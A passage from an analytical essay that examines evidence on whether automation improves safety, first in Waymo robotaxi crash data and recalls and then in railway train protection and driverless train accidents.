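Two adjustments help to explain this gap. Waymo multiplies the police figures by about 1.5 to account for the third of injury crashes that people don't report. It also weights the benchmark towards the parts of the city where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense areas with more crashes. Both adjustments are reasonable in principle, but together they have a very large effect. Comparing Waymo's own San Francisco rate of 0.67 with the IIHS figure of 1.27 gives a reduction of 47 percent instead of 90 percent.

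That test is harsh on Waymo, because its 0.67 includes minor alleged injuries that Teoh and colleagues might not have counted. It suggests that the direction of the result is reliable, but that its size depends heavily on the benchmark.

Waymo's reductions are smallest in rear-end crashes. Its cars had 88 rear-end crashes with injuries, compared with a predicted 169, and 15 injury crashes at junctions, compared with a predicted 404. In most of the 88, another driver probably hit a Waymo from behind, as in the IIHS data, and an automated car has limited ability to prevent that.

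### How much the other objections matter

Robotaxis often drive with nobody inside, so fewer people can get hurt. In the IIHS data, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty when they crashed. This makes the reduction in injuries look larger, though it can't explain the lower number of crashes. Among the occupied cars, 15 of 33 crashes caused an injury or had an unknown outcome. At that rate across all 64, the reduction in such crashes would be about 66 percent instead of 75. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes with an airbag deployment have fallen as much as injury crashes.

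Empty cars also add traffic. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California are now driven without a passenger. If that had been true during the IIHS study, and every empty mile was extra traffic, the crash rate would be about 2.6 per million miles with a passenger, still well below the human rate of 4.06.

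Waymo argues that it would have to increase total traffic by more than 80 percent to cause a net increase in crashes. This understates its case, because if Waymo cars have 80 percent fewer crashes per mile, crashes would rise only if more than five Waymo miles replaced each human mile.

Waymo's cars spend much of their time on slow streets. Roads with a limit of 25 mph or less accounted for 48 percent of their crashes but only 8 percent of human drivers' crashes (the limit was unknown for another 24 percent). Nobody has published the miles driven at each limit, so researchers can't correct for this. Slow city streets may have more crashes per mile but milder ones. If so, the comparison could make Waymo look worse than it is on crashes and better than it is on injuries.

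The mileage comes from Waymo, and no national rule requires operators to report it. But Waymo would have had to overstate its distance more than threefold to hide a crash rate as high as that of human drivers. The rear-end crashes allow a rough check that doesn't use mileage. Each two-vehicle rear-end crash between human drivers involves one striking car and one struck car, so the two totals are equal. Waymo's cars struck 2 vehicles and were struck 13 times. That imbalance is hard to explain without better driving, unless other drivers hit robotaxis unusually often.

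Critics also object that the average human driver is a low standard, because the average includes drunk drivers and old cars. Teoh and colleagues accept that beating it does not make a car "safe". Research by the reinsurer Swiss Re with Waymo addresses the objection about old cars. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's injury claims were 92 percent lower than those for all human-driven vehicles and 90 percent lower than those for human-driven models from 2018 to 2021. Nobody has a comparable figure for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

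Neither comparison covers freeways, where 22 percent of the human drivers' crashes happened. Recent events give little reason to assume that Waymo's record would hold there.

### Too few miles to judge deaths

Human drivers in the IIHS data were in fatal crashes 4,895 times in 222 billion miles, or about 22 times per billion miles. At that rate, they would be expected to have 1.1 fatal crashes in the 50 million miles Waymo drove. Waymo had none, but average human drivers would also have none over that distance about a third of the time.

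At the same rate, average human drivers would have about six fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles. Waymo does not list fatal crashes separately because, it says, it hasn't driven far enough to show a difference. Its category of serious injury or worse includes deaths and contains about three crashes, so at most about three were fatal, unless some are missing because the company could not get a police report. Average human drivers would have three or fewer fatal crashes over that distance about 15 percent of the time.

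The evidence on deaths therefore leans in Waymo's favour but is not conclusive. The figure of six is also rough, because the human rate includes fast main roads, on which Waymo probably drove less.

Fatal crash counts are also a noisy measure because they include crashes regardless of who was at fault. In Dallas in August 2026, a car hit a man and threw him against a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026). A count of fatal crashes could include this one, although it is weak evidence of how the Waymo was driving.

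### Mistakes that spread with the software

Crash rates leave out dangerous behaviour that doesn't end in a crash, and Waymo's cars have shown several kinds of it. In the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus that is picking up or dropping off children. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains how a software release in August 2025 led Waymo's cars to break this rule. The release changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. A car that had stopped for a bus could then determine that it was in the bus's way and drive on while the stop arm was still out.

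All 3,067 Waymo cars had the school bus fault. Police issued 12 citations, and no collisions occurred. A faulty software release puts the same error in every car in the fleet, whereas a human driver's misunderstanding about school buses affects only that person's driving. A repair can spread just as quickly, and Waymo updated every car within two weeks in November 2025.

The update doesn't seem to have been enough. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) mentions five more incidents after the update, and Waymo declined a request from authorities in Texas to suspend service in school districts. Phil Koopman, a prominent critic of the industry's safety claims, also judged that the recall had not fully fixed the problem (Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*). According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, NHTSA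 opened an inquiry on 6 November 2026 into whether the recall had worked, noting that most of the reported incidents came after the update.

One of the later incidents had a different cause, an error by a remote assistant. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, describes an empty Waymo in Austin that was the first vehicle to stop for a bus. The car sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car passed the bus, as did five human drivers.

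The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause, but the trade magazine School Bus Fleet ran an article titled *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026). The headline repeats the old habit of blaming human error without explaining why the software needed to ask a person or why one wrong answer was enough to send the car past children. The case also shows that Waymo's crash rate measures a service that relies partly on people, whose errors can affect the rate even when nobody is driving.

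Waymo has had similar trouble with closed or impassable roads. In May 2026 it recalled its fleet because, on faster roads, a car might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). In June it recalled 3,871 cars that could enter closed construction zones on freeways. It restricted freeway driving, then resumed it on 25 June, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

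The problem came back in the autumn, with eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Another Waymo tried to overtake police cars that were deliberately slowing the traffic. California banned Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*), and the company restricted freeway trips elsewhere. At the end of the month, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its cars over both the closed-lane incidents and the cars' failure to stay stopped when police signalled by hand.

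The freeway incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they do not raise Waymo's crash rate. But a car at freeway speed in a lane full of construction workers could kill several people at once. A low crash rate over 271 million miles is strong evidence about common kinds of crash but much weaker evidence about rare, severe ones.

### Other operators

These results apply to one company. Teoh and colleagues also counted 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, and 10 for Zoox, but lacked adequate mileage figures to calculate a crash rate for either. They judged that the Cruise car was or may have been the main contributor in 9 of its 41 driverless crashes, compared with 10 of 64 for Waymo, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

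Cruise stopped driverless operation in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. A human driver might well have hit her too, but would probably have noticed that she was under the car. Cruise and Waymo both ran Level 4 taxis in San Francisco, so people could not have predicted much about how either service would turn out from its automation level. For the same reason, we can't judge Tesla's robotaxis by Waymo's record.

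Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, a sceptical article on the car site Jalopnik, complains that crash data on automated cars is much harder to sort through than data on human drivers. Teoh and colleagues largely agree. They say their own method, which involves reading every crash description, is unsustainable as fleets grow, and they want every operator to report its mileage by month and place.

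### Driver assistance

Automatic emergency braking has the best evidence of any widely sold driver-assistance system. The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety, through which carmakers share data with NHTSA, reported in January 2025 that the braking system reduced crashes into the car ahead by 46 percent in models from 2015 to 2017 and by 52 percent in models from 2021 to 2023. It reduced frontal crashes with pedestrians and cyclists by only 9 percent.

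Researchers can measure these effects well because carmakers sold similar cars with and without the system to similar drivers. The benefit is large but covers a narrow range of crashes. Waymo puts rear-end crashes at about a quarter of all crashes, so halving them would prevent about an eighth of the total.

In 2024, IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, studied partial automation (Level 2) in Nissan and BMW models. They found no convincing evidence that it prevented crashes beyond those that warnings and emergency braking already prevented. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, described it as a convenience feature, like power windows or heated seats.

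Emergency braking leaves the driver in charge and steps in when the driver fails. Partial automation does more of the driving but relies on the person to step in when it makes a mistake, and as Bainbridge argued, people are poor at that job. Waymo's results are not evidence that a partially automated (Level 2) car is safer, because Waymo's cars don't depend on a bored person noticing a mistake in time.

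### 34, 72 or 94 percent?

The reductions predicted in 2020 were 34 percent in the IIHS scenario and 72 percent from PAVE, and a literal reading of NHTSA's survey gives 94 percent. The measured reduction of 68 percent seems to support PAVE's prediction, which lies inside the confidence interval. Waymo's 95 percent reduction for serious injuries seems to support the 94 percent figure even more strongly.

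However, the predictions covered all American crashes in a world where every car is automated, while the measurements cover one company's taxis driving among humans on city streets. In 54 of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS data, the researchers judged that the Waymo was not the main contributor. Many of those 54 crashes might not happen if the other cars were automated too, so the percentage could be quite different in the world PAVE had in mind, even with the same software.

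Even an exact match between the predicted and measured reductions would not show that the reasoning was right. PAVE assumed that automation prevents every crash in two classes, which make up 34 and 38 percent of the total, and none of the remaining 28 percent. If automation instead prevented 90 percent of the first class, 70 percent of the second and 40 percent of the third, all three assumptions would be wrong, but the total reduction would be 30.6 + 26.6 + 11.2, or about 68 percent, which equals the measured result.

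The 68 percent reduction does not contradict the low estimate either, because that estimate applied only to cars that made the same choices as people. The size of the reduction suggests that Waymo's cars make different choices.

As for the 94 percent, it would be exactly the same if Waymo's cars crashed twice as often as people do.

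## What has automation done for railway safety?

Railway automation covers two changes that affect safety differently: train protection, which brakes the train when the driver makes certain mistakes, and driverless operation. Railways have used train protection for decades, so researchers can estimate its effect on safety. The additional effect of removing the driver is harder to estimate because driverless railways almost always have train protection too.

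### How train protection works

Britain's basic system, the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS), uses pairs of transmitting loops between the rails. When a signal is red, a train that passes over the loops beside it brakes automatically. Some signals also have loops further back to stop trains that approach too fast. The first loop starts a timer on the train, and the brakes come on if the train reaches the second loop before the time runs out. With the loops 20 metres apart and a one-second timer, the system would stop any train going faster than 20 metres per second, or about 45 mph.

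If a driver passes a red signal, TPWS is designed to stop the train before it reaches a point where it could hit another one. It does not prevent the driver from passing the signal, and it works only where the railway has installed loops, mainly at junctions and other high-risk places. In *Train protection systems*, the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), Britain's rail regulator, describes TPWS as the legal minimum. Railways must install a higher level of protection where that is reasonably practicable.

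The European Train Control System (ETCS) provides that higher level by checking the train's speed continuously. The train receives a limit on how far and how fast it may go, and an onboard computer calculates the highest speed from which it could still stop in time. If the driver exceeds that speed, the computer applies the brakes. American positive train control works similarly, using satellite positioning, radio and a track database. Sumwalt (2018), then chairman of the NTSB, told Congress that the system first alerts the engineer to a lower speed limit and brakes only if the engineer does not respond properly.

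Train protection can apply a train's brakes but cannot ensure that the wheels grip the rails. On 21 October 2024, a train on an ETCS line at Talerddig in Wales failed to stop in a passing loop and collided head-on with another train at about 30 mph. RAIB (2026) reports that one passenger died. The rails were slippery at the time, according to RSSB's *Annual Health and Safety Report 2024/25*.

### British accidents before and after

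In *Fatal train accidents on Britain's main line railways*, Evans (2020) counts 81 fatal collisions, derailments and overruns from 1967 to the end of 2019, and judges that automatic train protection could have prevented 32 of them. Those 32 accidents killed 124 of the 321 people who died in all 81, so even perfect protection would have left about 60 percent of both the accidents and the deaths.

Train protection would not have prevented some of the accidents in the series, including the two deadliest. A broken rail derailed a train at Hither Green in 1967, killing 49 people. At Clapham Junction in 1988, a technician rewiring a signal had left an old wire in place, so the signal failed to turn red behind a train, and 35 people died in the collision that followed. The technician made a human error by almost any definition, but a train protection system linked to that signal would have treated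 the line as clear.

Evans's figures can be grouped into three periods, with the rate per billion train-kilometres in brackets:

| Period | Accidents that train protection could have prevented | Other fatal train accidents |
|---|---|---|
| 1967–1981 | 21 (3.2) | 28 (4.3) |
| 1982–2001 | 11 (1.3) | 19 (2.2) |
| 2002–2019 | 0 (0) | 2 (0.2) |

Britain finished installing TPWS at junction signals around 2003, and the preventable accidents stopped. TPWS may not account for all of that improvement, because the rate of other accidents fell by about 90 percent at the same time, and TPWS does not prevent accidents caused by broken rails or bad wiring. If the preventable accidents had fallen by the same proportion without TPWS, the expected number between 2002 and 2019 would have been about 1.2, with roughly a 30 percent chance of none.

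Fatal accidents are too rare to settle the question, so near misses are better evidence. According to a risk assessment of the Chiltern line published by ORR, TPWS and other measures together cut the risk from signals passed at danger by 90 percent. "Risk" here reflects both the number of events and how dangerous each one was. In a 2003 answer recorded in Hansard, a minister said that the most serious cases had fallen by 70 percent over 18 months, and acknowledged that TPWS was responsible for only part of the fall.

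Evans estimated that TPWS reduced the expected number of deaths in train accidents from 4.1 to 2.5 a year in 2003, a 39 percent reduction but only 1.6 lives a year. The rail industry's risk model gave higher figures of 6.7 deaths a year for 2002 and 4.4 for 2004, a 34 percent reduction. Some of that reduction would probably have happened without TPWS, since railway safety was already improving.

Signals passed at danger still account for about 30 percent of British train accident risk, according to RSSB's *SPAD Risk Subgroup*. The collision at Elstow, near Bedford, on 19 June 2026 was one of the worst for years. Railnews (2026) reports that a train stopped unexpectedly when a fault in its Automatic Warning System, an older device that warns drivers about signals, applied the brakes. White reports in *Interim report released on Elstow train collision in Bedfordshire* that the train behind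 passed the red signal protecting the stopped train at 58 mph, accelerated, and braked only 10 seconds before impact. Its driver died and more than 160 passengers were hurt.

The second train's acceleration suggests that no equipment braked it at the signal. RAIB is still investigating why it passed the signal, but Hutchinson (2026), in *Bedford train crash report highlights technical faults and missed warnings*, says the events also included alarms that nobody recognised. "Signal passed at danger" accurately labels the accident but leaves out the faulty safety device that stopped the first train.

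### The rest of Europe

ETSC's *European rail accident rate declined by 80% since 1990* (2021) summarises a later paper by Evans covering Europe as a whole. Signals passed at danger caused 40 percent of the accidents in the 1990s and 21 percent in the 2010s, a fall Evans attributed to the spread of train protection. Overall, collisions and derailments declined by around 6 percent a year.

Together, these figures imply that accidents beginning with a passed signal fell much faster than the rest. If accidents fall by 6 percent a year, 100 become about 29 after twenty years. Those that begin with a passed signal would fall from 40 to 6, or by 85 percent, and the rest from 60 to 23, or by 62 percent. Effective train protection should produce a difference of that size. However, according to PACTS, a British advisory council on transport safety, Evans's working paper on the same subject found that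 the mix of causes had not changed. The European evidence is therefore weaker than the 85 percent fall suggests.

Drivers do not seem to be making fewer mistakes. The European Union Agency for Railways' *Safety Overview 2023* (2023) found no recent fall in signals passed at danger, and an increase in cases where the train went beyond the danger point. Countries record these events differently, so the trend is uncertain. But collisions could fall even if the number of errors stayed steady, because train protection mostly acts after the driver has made the error.

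### Positive train control and its price

The NTSB campaigned for positive train control for decades. In its *Testimony on Amtrak* (2019), the board counted more than 150 accidents over 50 years that the system could have prevented, starting with a collision in Darien, Connecticut, in 1969. These accidents killed almost 300 people, or about six a year, compared with 263 killed at level crossings in 2024.

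The NTSB does not investigate every accident, so it has probably missed some minor ones that the system would have prevented, but few of the deadliest. The count is also based on the assumption that the equipment would have worked each time, so it is more a forecast of the benefit than a measurement.

Congress made the system compulsory in 2008, after a commuter train ran past a red signal at Chatsworth, California, and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. The FRA then had to write the detailed rule. Its economic analysis put the cost over 20 years at about $9.5 billion and the safety benefits at about $440 million, discounted at 7 percent a year. At 3 percent, the figures were $13.2 billion and $674 million. At both rates, the estimated costs were roughly 20 times the benefits.

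The NTSB's count leads to a similar conclusion. Preventing six deaths a year for 20 years saves 120 lives, so $9.5 billion comes to nearly $80 million per life. At the time, American regulators valued preventing a death at about $6 million. Including injuries and damage changes the result little. KSL's *Toll of railroads' speed control lag*, an Associated Press story, reports a total of nearly $385 million in property damage from the preventable accidents since 1970.

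Spending the money on other measures, such as removing dangerous crossings, would almost certainly have saved more lives. A defender of the system could reply that passengers have no control over the train and deserve more protection than a motorist who drives round a barrier. That is a reasonable ethical position, but it does not depend on how often human error appears in accident reports.

According to Fortune (2023), Congress extended the original 2015 deadline for positive train control twice, to the end of 2020. The derailment at DuPont happened two years after the first deadline. FreightWaves' *NTSB urges rail industry to take positive train control to the next* reports that Jennifer Homendy has since called the finished system "a safety win" while asking for more. The system was never meant to prevent most of the errors in American railway statistics. If a worker in a freight yard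 forgets to set a hand brake and a wagon rolls away, the accident counts as a human-factor accident, but positive train control will not stop it.

### How much is left for driverless trains to prevent?

Current European figures give a rough upper limit on the safety benefit of automation. *Railway deaths in the EU fall in 2024* (Higgins, 2025) reports 750 deaths in railway accidents that year, most of them people on the track without permission. *Rail Safety* (Evans, 2022) estimates that train accidents account for about 3 percent of railway deaths, excluding suicides.

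| | Deaths a year in the EU |
|---|---|
| All railway accidents | 750 |
| Train accidents (3 percent) | 22 |
| Train accidents that begin with a passed signal (21 percent of those) | 5 |

The last row is only approximate, because it applies Evans's share of accidents to deaths. If fitting modern train protection everywhere prevented 80 percent of these deaths, it would save about four lives a year, and removing the driver as well could save at most one more. Deaths from excessive speed would add to both numbers, and a single disaster can kill more people than the estimate for a whole year. But the order of magnitude is probably right, since most of the 750 people were on the track rather than on a train.

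Removing the driver does little to protect people on the track. At main-line speeds, a train can need a kilometre or more to stop, which is often further than a driver or a camera can see. Walls, fences and platform-edge doors keep people away from trains whether or not the trains have drivers.

Platform doors are the main reason to be careful with safety claims for unattended metros. Many new driverless lines have them, so passengers fall in front of trains less often there. But Chung and colleagues (2016) found that full-height platform doors also reduced suicides by 89 percent (confidence interval 57 to 97 percent) at stations in Seoul where trains had drivers. Vancouver and Nuremberg run driverless trains without platform doors and rely on sensors to detect people on the track. Comparing an old line with drivers to a new driverless line with doors would wrongly count lives saved by the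 doors as a benefit of automation.

The potential benefit of platform doors is also much larger. Eurostat counts 2,357 suicides on EU railways in 2024, separately from the 750 accidental deaths. If a tenth of the suicides happened at platforms where doors were practical (an invented share), and the doors worked as well as in Seoul, they would prevent about 210 deaths a year. Installing platform doors on main lines is difficult because different trains have doors in different places.

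### What the driver used to do

On an unattended line, equipment or staff elsewhere must take over the driver's other tasks, such as noticing obstacles, checking that nobody is caught in the doors, and getting passengers out when a train breaks down in a tunnel.

None of these is easy, even with staff present. In January 2022, an elderly passenger died after becoming caught between the train and the platform doors on Shanghai's unattended Line 15. In 2023, passengers who feared a fire climbed out of a train at Clapham Common in London, although it had a driver. RAIB's *Annual Report for 2024* links that evacuation with other incidents in which staff had to move suddenly from a quiet routine to a demanding task. Bainbridge described this difficulty in 1983. On an unattended railway, control-room staff face it instead, and one person may be responsible for many trains.

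Unattended metros have operated since Lille opened its first line in 1983, and serious collisions have been rare. They have also been rare on modern metros with drivers, so it is hard to say how much difference the driver makes. The failures on unattended lines have varied. In Osaka in 1993, a train failed to stop at a terminus and injured more than 200 people. In Yokohama in 2019, a broken wire left a train's motors set to the old direction although the control system had registered a change, and the train ran backwards into the buffers.

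In May 2021, a head-on collision on Kuala Lumpur's driverless Kelana Jaya line injured 213 people. An employee was manually driving an empty train after a fault and hit a driverless train carrying passengers. Malaysia's transport minister blamed the employee's negligence, so the accident was attributed to driver error even though the line's trains normally run without drivers.

### Fort Totten

On 22 June 2009, a Washington Metro train running under automatic control hit a stationary train near Fort Totten station, killing nine people. The system located trains with track circuits, which send an electrical signal through the rails of each section. A train's wheels short-circuit the signal, so the system counts a section as occupied when the signal stops reaching the receiver. An equipment fault let a stray signal reach the receiver even while a train was standing in the section, so the system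 registered the section as empty and commanded the train behind to keep going. Its operator applied the emergency brake too late to prevent the collision.

The NTSB listed the track circuit failure first in its probable cause. It also named the transit authority's failure to regularly use a test that would have found the fault. The authority had developed that test after a similar failure near Rosslyn in 2005, when the operators of two trains noticed they were about to hit a train ahead and braked by hand.

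Fort Totten counts as an equipment failure with organisational causes, and the Rosslyn incidents do not appear in accident totals because drivers prevented the collisions. Anyone using accident records to estimate the benefit of removing drivers would therefore count the deaths but miss these interventions. Washington stopped running its trains automatically after the Fort Totten accident and began to restore automatic operation only in December 2024.

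### Joo Koon

Singapore's East West Line had a similar failure in software in November 2017, while engineers were replacing its signalling and trains had to run on both the old and new systems. A software safeguard kept a protected zone around each train during the changeover. One train lost this protection after passing over a faulty signalling circuit, and it then stopped at Joo Koon station. The train behind also stopped, but after about a minute it moved forward and hit the first at roughly 16 km/h, injuring 38 people.

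The new system had treated the six-car train in front as a three-car train, so it calculated that there was more free track than there was. The authorities and the supplier, Thales, attributed the accident to the removal of the software safeguard. Both trains had drivers, but nobody officially attributed the collision to driver error. Thales and the operator had, however, decided how to run two signalling systems side by side, so the label "software fault" can hide an organisational cause, just as "driver error" can hide a design fault.

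### Adamuz

On 18 January 2026, the rear coaches of a high-speed train operated by Iryo derailed at Adamuz in southern Spain, and a Renfe Alvia train coming the other way ran into them. Forty-six people died. Both drivers had clear signals, and both trains had protection systems.

Three earlier trains had matching notches in their wheels, which led CIAF (2026), Spain's rail accident commission, to suggest within a week that the rail had broken at a weld before the Iryo train arrived. According to CIAF's second-by-second timeline, released on 10 March, the train protection worked as designed. The derailing coaches apparently damaged a set of points, which turned the signal for the opposite track red. The protection system immediately applied the Alvia's emergency brakes at 216 km/h. Six seconds later, when the train had slowed to 204 km/h, its recorder stopped, presumably on impact.

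The rail may have been broken for about 22 hours. *Adamuz accident investigators warn of risk of another tragedy* (Sáiz-Pardo, 2026) describes a November report by AITAT, the commission's successor. The evening before the accident, the voltage in the track circuit dropped from 2.182 to 1.540 volts after a train passed, and it stayed there until the accident. Another 47 trains crossed the break before then. Track circuits can reveal a broken rail because the break interrupts the current, but here enough current evidently still got through.

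AITAT concluded that detecting the break would "in all probability" have prevented the derailment. Under the EU's definition, the failure to detect the break was therefore a causal factor, as was the break itself. The agency made a recommendation on detecting broken rails before its final report, according to El Español's *La AITAT cree que el choque de Adamuz fue por una rotura* (2026).

Other investigators have focused on why the rail broke. Europa Press' *Los peritos judiciales apuntan a la rotura de la soldadura de carril* (2026) reports that three court-appointed experts named the weld as the most probable cause. Euronews' *A bad weld and sinking ground likely cause of Spanish train crash* (2026) adds that staff may never have followed up a track defect flagged three months earlier, and that key tests are still pending. According to RTVE's *La Guardia Civil señala fallos en la seguridad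 de la vía* (2026), Spain's Guardia Civil has told the judge that there were failures in track safety and that Adif, which manages the line, had received warnings.

These provisional findings suggest that the track and its maintenance were at fault, not either driver. If the experts are right, someone made a bad weld and someone else failed to notice it. Both mistakes would count as human error under a broad definition, but a driverless train would also have derailed on that rail.

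Train drivers also help find broken rails. Of the 44 found since 2017 in Adif's records, track systems detected 18, infrastructure workers 17 and train drivers 9, or about a fifth. The drivers presumably felt or heard something wrong as they crossed the break. A railway without drivers would need another way to detect the breaks they now find.

### Driverless trains on main lines

Main lines are harder to automate than metros because they have level crossings, open country and many kinds of train. The largest driverless operation is in Western Australia, where the mining company Rio Tinto has run iron-ore trains with nobody on board since 2018. In May 2024, one of them hit stationary wagons, but nobody was injured.

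Passenger trials are more cautious. On the Kashii Line in Japan, trains have run automatically since March 2024 with an attendant at the front who has no driver's licence. In the Czech Republic, the signalling company AŽD began carrying passengers on a short rural line in 2025, using a train that monitors the track with cameras and laser sensors while a driver on board supervises. These projects can show that the technology works and what kinds of obstacle it misses.

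Accident statistics cannot show that driverless trains are safer. Evans's trend implies about 0.29 fatal accidents per billion train-kilometres in Britain in 2019. Driverless trains would have to run about 10 billion train-kilometres without a fatal accident to show with 95 percent confidence that they do better. At 2019 traffic levels, all the trains on the British network together would take more than 17 years to cover that distance.
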